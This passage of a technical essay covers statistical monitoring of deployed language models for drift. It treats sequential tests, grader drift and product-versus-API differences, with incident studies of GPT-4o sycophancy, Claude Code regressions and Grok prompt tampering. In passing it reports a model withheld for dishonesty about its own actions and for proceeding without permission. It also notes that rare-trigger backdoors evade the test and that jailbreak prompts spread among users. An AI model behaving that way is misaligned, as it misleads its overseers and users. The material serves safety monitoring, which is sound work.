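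They tried this zero-tolerance version on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on unsafe answers to undo its safety training and saved ten versions during this training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered version of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts.

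For the version with a tolerance, they set $\epsilon$ to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only Llama 3's sampling settings, such as temperature. They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, none of which asked for toxic text. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected all of them at low tolerances. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was even more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less.

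The choice of tolerance can decide the result, even when the rule for setting it sounds reasonable. In a test of translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between a model's results with simple prompts and its results with prompts that included worked examples. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the test almost always distinguished the model from a better translation model after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the same rule gave 0.0604, about eight times as high, and the test found no difference from a better translation model in 600 prompts.

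The evidence on false alarms is thinner than the evidence on detection. Most settings had only 24 repetitions, so one false alarm makes the rate about 4%. In two settings with a tolerance, three of the 24 tests were false alarms, which chance alone would produce about 12% of the time in a given setting. Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) after every batch. Its false-alarm rates for the three models were 8.3%, 0% and 8.3%, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for their own test. This difference of four false alarms against one fits the theory but is weak evidence for it.

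The test also reacts to improvements. The change in the translation example was an improvement, and a model that became less toxic would set off the same alarm. Hundreds of prompts were enough partly because of the type of behaviour being measured. Every answer's toxicity score is informative, whereas if a harm occurs in 1% of runs, 99 of every 100 answers are uninformative. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't suited to backdoors, which make a model misbehave only after a rare trigger.

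In all of these experiments, the two models differed from the first prompt, so the experiments don't measure how long detection takes when a model changes after thousands of unchanged runs. By then, the network would have trained mostly on data without a difference, and any tolerance above zero would have reduced the evidence. With a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.0038, 1,000 prompts to identical models reduce the evidence by a factor of about 45. A permanent monitor would therefore need restarts here too.

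### Monitoring one answer or weeks of answers

Research on "online monitoring" of language models covers two tasks: stopping a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, and detecting changes in the model over many answers.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor individual answers or conversations. A second model rates how safe the text looks after each step, and an alarm goes off the first time the rating falls below a fixed threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the monitor interrupts only a chosen share of safe answers, such as 10%. This simple rule did about as well as more complicated monitors based on e-processes. It often caught slightly fewer wrong solutions to mathematics problems, but it caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. One of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm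 limit for one model at the two strictest settings.

The quality of the ratings mattered more than the statistics. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset using a rating model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in another using a general safety filter.

This result doesn't count against using e-processes to monitor over weeks, because the threshold of Schirmer and colleagues is valid only if new conversations resemble the labelled examples, and drift makes them differ. The two kinds of monitor work well together, since a tester can use CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts to track the share of conversations in which the single-answer monitor raises an alarm.

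*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a discussion paper without experiments, covers the longer timescale. Xie proposes recording each whole interaction, including the prompt, the answer and any feedback, and reducing it to a score for the property of interest. A change-point method such as CUSUM then checks whether the scores still behave as they did in a reference period. Xie suggests monitoring refusals, calibration and error rates for particular groups of users in this way.

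Li also monitors a stream of answers and reports experiments, some of which compare an e-process with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM. Both methods used a fixed set of answers with human scores to detect a change in the AI judge that scored the answers. In one experiment, Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model. The e-process detected the change in 97% of streams with one dataset and 83% with the other, while Page–Hinkley detected it in 8% and 40%. Both kept false alarms within the intended 10%, but Page–Hinkley needed 60 extra streams without a change to set its threshold.

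CUSUM had the advantage in the harm-rate example, but here the change came only a quarter of the way through each stream, so the e-process had little time to lose evidence beforehand. The e-process also adjusted its bets to the recent data. After months without a change, CUSUM might well do better.

### Many contexts at once

Pooling across contexts can hide a change from a continuous monitor. Suppose a tester follows 20 contexts with equal numbers of runs and a harm rate of 1% in each, and the rate then rises to 3% in one of them. The pooled rate rises only to 1.1%. The evidence in the pooled e-process doesn't begin to grow until the rate reaches 1.8%, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm.

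Li found the same thing in an experiment where answers got slightly worse on one topic. A pooled e-process never detected the decline, whether a stronger AI judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, but separate e-processes for each topic detected it with the same numbers of scores.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the alarm threshold for each of the 20 separate e-processes has to be 400 instead of 20. If the rate in a context is 3% from the start, this less than doubles the average delay, from 260 to about 485 runs in that context. But if the rate rises in all 20 contexts at once, a pooled e-process needs only about 260 runs in total, or 13 per context.

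A tester can cover both cases with one alarm by adding half of the pooled e-process to half of the average of the 20 separate ones. This combination is also an e-process, so the threshold stays at 20. It delays the alarm by only about 50 runs in either case.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes a further problem with monitors that run for years. Any method with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually flag a context even if none has changed. If the tester stops to write a report at that moment, every context flagged in the report is a false alarm. Raising the threshold delays this but doesn't prevent it, so no such method can guarantee a low share of false alarms at every moment a tester might report.

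They solve this by letting the permitted share of false alarms grow with the expected length of monitoring. A tester who will monitor for at most 10,000 rounds on average, and accepts that an expected 10% of flagged contexts will be false alarms, divides 10% by 10,000 to get an error level of 0.00001 per round. With 20 contexts and a Shiryaev–Roberts monitor in each, a single context must reach a value of 20/0.00001, or 2 million, before the tester flags it. If five contexts are flagged together, each needs to reach only 400,000. As in the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the threshold is lower when several contexts look suspicious. The contexts don't have to be independent, but each monitor must remain valid even if the tester looks at all of them to decide when to stop.

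### Late and missing grades

A monitor can use a run only after someone has graded it. If human graders take three days and the tester makes 200 runs a day, every alarm comes 600 runs later than it would with immediate grading. The false-alarm guarantee still holds despite the delay. Ramdas shows that a monitor can count graded runs instead of days, so a week without grades doesn't use up any of the permitted false alarms.

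However, the guarantee can fail if the runs are graded out of order. Suppose 1,000 runs contain ten harmful answers, exactly the expected number, and the graders look at the most suspicious runs first. All ten harmful answers might then be among the first 50 grades. Multiplying the evidence by 3 ten times and by 0.98 forty times raises it from 1 to about 26,000, which sets off the alarm even though the model is normal. The tester should therefore enter the grades in the order of the runs, even if this means waiting for a slow one.

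When good grades are expensive, a tester can combine them with cheap ones. In Li's monitor, a cheap AI judge scores every answer and a stronger one scores a random sample. The monitor uses the differences between their scores on the sample to correct the cheap judge's scores on the other answers. It can raise the chance of using the stronger judge when evidence of a change starts to grow, as long as that chance depends only on earlier results.

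Grading cost 43% as much when the stronger judge graded 30% of answers as when it graded all of them. Li tested this setup on the kind of failure where cheap grades help least, a drop in quality that the cheap judge could not detect. The drop affected only one topic. The monitor caught it in 41 of 60 streams with one dataset and 56 of 60 with the other.

### Runs that depend on one another

E-processes require the chance of a harmful answer to be at most 1% at every run, given everything that happened before. The runs don't have to be independent, but the false-alarm guarantee fails if earlier results push the chance of a harmful answer on the next run above 1%.

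Repeating prompts is the easiest way to make a CUSUM monitor raise false alarms too often. Suppose a tester runs each prompt five times in a row, and 1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer while the rest never do. The overall harm rate is 1%, which is the rate the monitor is set up for. But the first bad prompt gives five harmful answers in a row, and four are enough to take the CUSUM past its threshold of 70. The first false alarm will therefore come after about 500 runs on average, instead of the expected 10,000.

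To fix this, the tester updates the evidence once per prompt instead of once per run. The tester counts a prompt as harmful if any of its five answers is harmful, and uses the share of such prompts as the baseline. Shuffling the runs would weaken the pattern, but a second harmful answer to the same prompt would still be more likely than the monitor's calculation allows for.

Real use creates the same problem in less obvious ways. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier answers, and that tools and feedback link one interaction to the next. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards will probably use it again, and may share it. Harmful answers then come in bursts even though the model hasn't changed. A developer can update the evidence once per user per day, which removes bursts caused by one person but not those caused by a prompt that spreads between users. An alarm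 set off by such a prompt would wrongly indicate drift, though the developer would still want to know about the prompt.

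## Testing the whole product, and changes that release checks missed

A monitor on an API covers only the model that programmers reach through it, but most people use models inside products such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Claude Code. The company behind a product sets the system prompt and the defaults, decides how much of a long conversation the model receives, and may store facts about the user from earlier chats. All of this can affect the model's behaviour.

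### The gap between model and product

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compares how seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded to the same prompts through the API and the chat websites in spring 2026. The chat products scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but some individual differences were larger, including some where the chat product scored higher. For the five systems whose system prompts were in circulation, the average gap on a single benchmark was 6.5 points regardless of direction, though some of that is noise.

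The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Each item describes a personal dispute in two versions, with right and wrong reversed. The rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the narrator in both versions was 28.4 points higher in the chat product than through the API.

Adding the circulated system prompts to the API requests reduced the average gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, and changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the chat product and the API used the same weights. Still, outsiders apparently can't learn how a chat product behaves by imitating it through the API.

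The gap can also distort comparisons between versions. OpenAI's documentation presents two of its API endpoints as a way to test the models behind ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared those endpoints with ChatGPT, using 56 conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API than in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved less harmfully than GPT-4o in both settings, but testing only through the API would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

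Each model had only 14 conversations per route, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for the GPT-5 endpoint with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back), and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The endpoint's name ends in "latest", so it was not a pinned version.

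Products can also change while the API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In the next round, the API score was still 75, but the web score averaged 5.5. For other models, the web score could be higher or lower than the API score, so there is no standard correction to apply.

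Memory is difficult to test because a fresh test account has none. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models received the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts from those chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement with the user, but not in every model (Llama 4 Scout was an exception). A tester could create a few accounts with realistic histories and treat each as a context.

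Testing the bare model is also useful. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without a system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. The Claude.ai product adds a system prompt and a classifier that triggers a banner with helplines, so it may well be safer than these tests suggest. Long conversations, however, make the model's responses less safe. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 56% of the longer test conversations.

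In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed the problem. Tests of the models without that prompt would therefore make Claude.ai look worse than it is. But as Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains, such updates don't apply to the API. Unless it wrote its own fix, a company that built a counselling app on the API would get the regression, and Claude.ai's test results would make its app look better than it is.

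### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

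OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks that the update had passed. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the A/B test liked it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

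A finer breakdown of the results would probably not have helped much. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, how much people used the model, and similar signals. Flattery tends to raise all of these, so separate estimates for each type of conversation might have shown approval rising everywhere, perhaps most of all where flattery did the most harm. The A/B test was also a weak check because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signal, so training had rewarded the model for much the same thing that the test measured.

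Counting conversations by type might have been more useful than breaking down ratings. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A count would have shown this, and someone might then have written the missing test.

Testing the changes one at a time was also misleading. The update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

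OpenAI used to test for deception mainly to track progress, but later promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy but had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports that safety was the reason. Neither report gives rates, but a single overall score could easily have hidden these two regressions because the model had also become less lazy.

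### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began complaining that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Live | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those on the default setting |
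| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those left idle for over an hour |
| System prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | All sessions with the new prompt |

Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Alarms on API endpoints could not have detected the problems either, because the API was unaffected.

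Anthropic's checks had mostly caught the effect of the first change, which made medium effort the default. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the new default, then reversed it when they said they would rather wait. An average over all tasks may have understated the loss on the hardest ones, but Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown by difficulty.

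The bug is the best example of a change hidden in an average. The product was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but the bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn too. The model kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its approach. Suppose idle sessions are 10% of the total and their success rate fell from 60% to 45%, while the rate for other sessions stayed at 60%. The overall rate would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, and detecting that fall would take about 100 times as many sessions as detecting the fall among idle sessions alone.

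Few testers would think of grouping sessions by how long they had been idle. In this case, however, the change itself identified the right group, because Anthropic had designed it to affect only idle sessions. For any change like this, a tester can compare the affected sessions with the rest. Idle sessions may involve harder work, so the useful figure is the difference between the two changes over time,

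$$D = (a' - a) - (b' - b),$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the affected sessions' success rates before and after, and $b$ and $b'$ are those of the others. If the idle sessions fell by 15 points and the others by 3, for example because of a run of harder tasks, $D$ is −12 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together.

The bug seldom appeared inside the company, so no breakdown of internal results would have been enough to reveal it. It passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Once Anthropic was looking for the cause, it took over a week to find and confirm.

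Idle sessions are common for some users, although Anthropic called them a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 open when he read the company's explanation. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones. A user like him would learn very little from a test suite made up of fresh sessions.

The third change affected everyone who had the new prompt, so comparing groups of users would not have revealed it. It was an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how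 many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were. A single drop among many could be luck, though this is less likely because both models showed it.

Some users supported their complaints with data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first, and was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. But counting an agent's actions, such as the files it reads before an edit, needs no grader and works on every session, so it may reveal a change sooner than success rates would.

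All of this concerned code quality, and Anthropic published no safety results for the affected sessions. An agent that forgets why it avoided a risky step might also be less safe, but that is a guess.

### Grok, 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions for these replies so that Grok would give a specific answer on a political topic. For several hours it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One of them, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), began with a question about a baseball player's statistics.

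xAI called the change unauthorized and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted. The company promised to publish its system prompts, change its review process and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to SpaceDaily.

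Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that went live at about 11 PM on July 7. The update accidentally restored old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. xAI noticed the replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours. Staff then experimented with removing parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible.

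Journalists emphasised a different change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had edited Grok's public prompt to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed that line on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Both changes may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much each did. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders notice an edit, but only if they can see every instruction that reaches the model.

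Pooling had nothing to do with the May incident. The change bypassed review, so whatever tests xAI normally ran on prompts probably made no difference. Even a very small test would have been enough: if one reply in ten mentioned South Africa, 30 questions about other subjects would have had a 96% chance of revealing it. The remedy is a technical barrier that stops any prompt from going live until it passes the tests.

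Catching the problem in the July update would have required a more realistic test. xAI found that the restored instructions made Grok reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hateful ones. Tests using isolated questions might have missed this, and so might an average over ordinary threads. A separate test on threads containing extremist posts would probably have exposed the problem, if it ran the same code that produced the public replies. In its statement, xAI doesn't mention any tests that the update had passed.

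### A verbal habit that spread

A harmless case from OpenAI shows why it is useful to break results down by context, and why it is risky to fix only the context that stands out. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that staff broke the mentions down by setting and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Per response, the word appeared nearly 80 times as often with that personality as without it (66.7/2.5 compared with 33.3/97.5).

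This led OpenAI to the cause, a training signal for the Nerdy personality that had favoured answers with creatures in them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but the next model, GPT-5.5, used these words even more often than GPT-5.4 had without the personality. During training, mentions had grown by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rate without the prompt was so low at first that a tester who looked only at percentage points would have seen almost no change there. A tester who looked at ratios would have seen that the habit was spreading. The choice of measure could have mattered a great deal if the habit had been dangerous.

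### Checking a change to a product

After these incidents, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change. It makes sense to run the suite for changes to default settings, memory and context handling too, since two of the three Claude Code changes involved no new prompt. The suite should include long conversations, resumed sessions and accounts with stored memories. It should also include behaviours that nobody expects the change to affect, because tests chosen to suit the change tend to miss side effects.

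If the new version does worse, the tester needs to find out which change caused this. The two simple ways to do so can each fail. The table shows a hypothetical update with three changes, A, B and C, and the rate of harmful answers in each version. In the first case, A and B cause harm only when combined, and in the second, either one is enough to cause it.

| Version | Harmful only together | Either one enough |
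|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 2% |
| Old plus A | 2% | 8% |
| Old plus B | 2% | 8% |
| Old plus C | 2% | 2% |
| New, with all three | 8% | 8% |
| New without A | 2% | 8% |
| New without B | 2% | 8% |
| New without C | 8% | 8% |

Adding the changes one at a time finds nothing in the first case, which may be what happened with GPT-4o, and removing them one at a time finds nothing in the second. With ten changes, doing both means testing 22 versions, including the old and new ones, while testing every combination would mean testing 1,024. Removal should usually come first, because it starts from the version people will use.

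The next step is a gradual rollout, which gives the new version to a small random share of users. Both groups use the product at the same time, so a shift in inputs affects them alike, and any difference between them beyond noise comes from the update. The tester should assign versions by user rather than by session, because memory carries over between sessions.

A gradual rollout limits the harm mainly because people are slow to react. Suppose a product has $T$ sessions a day and gives the new version to a share $s$ of users. The tester needs $n$ sessions with the new version to detect a problem, and grading, deciding and rolling back take another $d$ days. The number of sessions exposed is about

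$$n + sTd .$$

With a million sessions a day, an $n$ of 2,000 and a $d$ of three days, a full release exposes about three million sessions. A release to 1% of users exposes 32,000, and collecting the first 2,000 sessions takes only about five hours.

Small groups take longer to test. A type of use that makes up 1% of sessions would supply only 100 sessions a day at that stage, so it would take 20 days to reach 2,000. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the smallest group that matters rather than the total number of sessions. Anthropic's plan to add soak periods (waiting times before a wider release) for changes that might reduce intelligence is consistent with this. Some faults also take time to appear, as the bug in idle sessions did.

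The safest way to compare groups within a rollout is to define them by something the update can't affect, such as a user's language or previous habits. For example, if a worse model makes people abandon their sessions more often, the idle sessions in the two halves of the experiment are no longer comparable. The comparison also has to include the behaviours that matter. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was already a small rollout, and it failed because it measured approval instead.

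Outside testers can do much less of this. The researchers who compared chat products with APIs limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to respect the providers' limits. At that pace, the 157,000 runs needed to detect a doubling from 1% in each of 20 contexts would take over four months, and the product would probably change in the meantime. Terms of service may also forbid automated use of a chat website. A developer could solve both problems by giving testers an endpoint that runs the complete product, including its system prompt, memory and filters. Kirgis and colleagues, who had assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand, ask for something similar.

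## Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that a measured rate has probably risen, but not why. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives three causes of wrong answers that look alike from outside but need different repairs: a provider's unannounced update, an out-of-date document index and a missing check in the product. A safety tester also has to consider chance, a shift in what users ask and a change in the grader.

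If the possible harm is serious, a developer should restore the old version before investigating. Before restoring it, they should save the current settings and recent transcripts, because the fault may be hard to reproduce later.

### Finding out what changed

The order below starts with the cheapest check.

1. Score the stored old answers again with the current grader. This needs no new runs of the model. If the old answers now get the higher rate too, the grader has changed.
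2. Rerun the fixed set of prompts from the earlier safety tests. If their rate hasn't moved, the likeliest cause is input shift, but the fault could also affect only requests that the set doesn't contain. To find out which, give a sample of recent user requests to the old version. If it does just as badly on them, the inputs have changed. If it does better, the model or the product has.
3. Run the pinned version beside the current one, on the same day, with the same prompts and grader. If only the current version is worse, the change came with it. If the pinned version is also worse than its own stored answers, the cause is something the two share, such as the serving stack or the test software.
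4. Switch off the product changes made since the last good result, one at a time. If no single removal helps, add them to the old version one at a time.
5. Break down the results of every step by context.

The new runs in steps 2 and 3 also show whether the alarm was due to chance, as long as the tester leaves out the runs that set it off.

Step 3 depends on the provider keeping the old model version available. During the study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider restricted access to an old version that the researchers were still using. Stored answers are the only substitute for a version that is no longer available, so testers should collect plenty of them while they still have access.

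### A rise that came from the grader

Suppose a tester gives a model the same 2,000 prompts in March and June but uses a different grader each time. The first grader flags 40 of the March answers as harmful, and the second flags 70 of the June answers, a rise of nearly three standard errors. The tester then has both graders score both sets of answers.

| | March grader | June grader |
|---|---|---|
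| March answers | 40 | 68 |
| June answers | 41 | 70 |

The two numbers in each row are scores for the same answers, so the difference between them comes from the grader. Within each column the grader is the same, and the scores show that the model has barely changed. If the March grader no longer exists, the tester can still fill in three of the four cells, which is enough to separate the grader's effect from the model's.

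This result may still be bad news. Suppose the June grader flags 30 March answers that the old one passed, and passes two that the old one flagged. People should read those 32 answers. If they find that 24 of the 30 are harmful and that the two newly passed answers are harmless, the March rate was about 3.1%, not 2%. A developer who had set a limit of 2.5% should not have released the model in March.

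Graders do change in this way, sometimes without any action by the tester. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, a Gemini grader gave different labels to the same 150 answers in a later round. The command-line program the researchers used to reach Gemini had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before their prompt, which probably caused the change. A Claude grader agreed with its own earlier labels on 95.3% of the same answers, so the researchers made Claude the main grader. They also locked the program to one version. To compare answers from before and after the update, they scored both on the same day, using samples of 150 to represent the older sets.

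Samples of that size are too small for rare behaviours. In the example above, the tester could re-score all 40 flagged March answers and 110 of the 1,960 others. Those 110 would contain only one or two of the 30 newly flagged answers, so the estimate of 30 would have a standard error of about 23. Re-scoring every answer is usually worth the extra work.

An even smaller check can work when every answer gets an informative score. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that a newer version of an AI essay grader moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that re-scoring just 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in the study. With the harm grader above, by contrast, 20 random answers would have only a 26% chance of including a newly flagged answer. The essay study also found that averaging repeated scores from one grader makes the result more stable but no more accurate.

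A new grader version can also become worse at telling answers apart. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested graders on research proposals. After a move from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals got the same score as each other, and 59% of those previously in the top 30% dropped out of it. After such a change, a tester who counts scores above a threshold could see the harm rate jump or fall to almost nothing.

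Graders that run inside chatbot products may drift from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Web search may explain some of this, since the news changes. The drift also varied across items, so the stored answers used to check a grader should cover every context.

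Li automates the check by having the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of human-scored answers, called anchors, while the main monitor tracks new answers. The rule attributes the alarm to the grader if the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items after it.

This rule works only with enough anchors. In one experiment, Li made the grader much harsher and left the product unchanged. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five items, the rule did not attribute the alarm to the product in any of 60 streams. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, it did so in 48 of 60, because the main monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors did. A team with too few anchors could withdraw a product that had not got worse.

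When both the grader and the product had changed, the rule with 200 anchors attributed the alarm to the grader in all 60 streams. Li designed it that way because an alarm based on a changed grader's scores isn't reliable evidence about the product. After such a result, the tester still has to re-score the recent answers and check the product.

A grader that becomes more lenient is more dangerous than one that becomes harsher, because it can hide a real rise in harm so that no alarm goes off. Testers should re-score stored answers on a schedule as well as after alarms. Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning no monitoring caught them. That figure is a poor guide to how common silent failures are, because it leaves out failures that nobody ever noticed.

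### A rise that came from one context

Suppose a monitor tracking a health assistant raises an alarm in July. The tester reruns a fixed set of 2,000 prompts, 200 from each of ten types.

| Type of prompt | Harmful in June | Harmful in July |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 4 | 27 |
| Nine other types together | 36 | 35 |
| All | 40 | 62 |

Rescoring the June answers with the current grader gives 41, so the grader is not the cause. Input shift is not the cause either, because the prompts are the same. The overall rise is about two standard errors, but the rise for medication is more than four. Even allowing for ten comparisons, a rise that large would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

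Since June, the company has moved to a new model version, changed the system prompt and added document search. The tester writes 400 new medication prompts and runs them on five versions of the product.

| Version tested | Harmful answers in 400 |
|---|---|
| June product | 8 |
| July product | 52 |
| July product with the June model | 50 |
| July product without the new system prompt | 9 |
| July product without document search | 53 |

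The new system prompt is responsible. Perhaps it asks for shorter answers, so the assistant now leaves out warnings about combining drugs. Going back to the June model, which many teams would try first, would have fixed almost nothing. After correcting the prompt, the tester should rerun all ten types, because the correction can have side effects.

### Which earlier results still count

Once the tester knows what changed, they must decide which earlier safety results still describe the model. If only the grader changed, the model's old answers are still valid and only need rescoring. If only the system prompt changed, results from tests run without a system prompt are still valid. For the remaining results, a tester could follow one of three rules.

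The strictest rule is to discard all old results after any change, which requires a full new test each time. A product that changes every week and needs 4,000 runs per test would use 208,000 runs a year. A team that can't do that many will run smaller tests, and its typical mistake will be to draw conclusions from noise. The rule also gives staff a reason to call a change too minor to count, and it does nothing about silent changes.

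Another rule is to keep old results until a test shows a difference. This takes few new runs, but it tends to keep results that are out of date, because small tests miss most changes. Suppose a model gave harmful answers in 40 of 4,000 runs before an update, and the tester makes 200 runs after it. If the rate has doubled to 2%, a test that needs at least five harmful answers to detect a change will miss it 63% of the time. When that happens, the tester adds the new runs to the old ones and reports a rate of about 1%, with a misleadingly narrow interval. Requiring the new runs to pass a non-inferiority test before combining them would be safer, but it takes many more runs.

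The remaining rule gives old results less weight as they age and as changes accumulate. Suppose each known change typically moves the behaviour rate by $\tau_c$, and silent changes typically move it by $\tau_t$ in a month. If these movements are independent, $n$ old runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)/n + c\,\tau_c^2 + t\,\tau_t^2}$$

new runs after $c$ changes and $t$ months. With a rate of 1%, a $\tau_c$ of half a percentage point and no silent changes, 4,000 old runs are worth about 360 new ones after one change, 97 after four and 39 after ten.

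The drawback of this rule is that it requires estimates of $\tau_c$ and $\tau_t$. A developer can estimate them from the measured effects of past updates, after subtracting noise, but an outsider seldom has data on enough updates. When the rule errs, it usually adjusts too little after a rare, large change. The table shows the result under each rule after one change in the example above.

| Harmful in 200 new runs | Discard old results | Keep until a test shows a difference | Reduce their weight |
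|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% |

In the second row, discarding the old results gives the estimate closest to the new data, but its 95% interval goes from 0.8% to 5.0%. In the last row, giving the old results less weight produces an estimate less than half the rate that the new runs clearly show.

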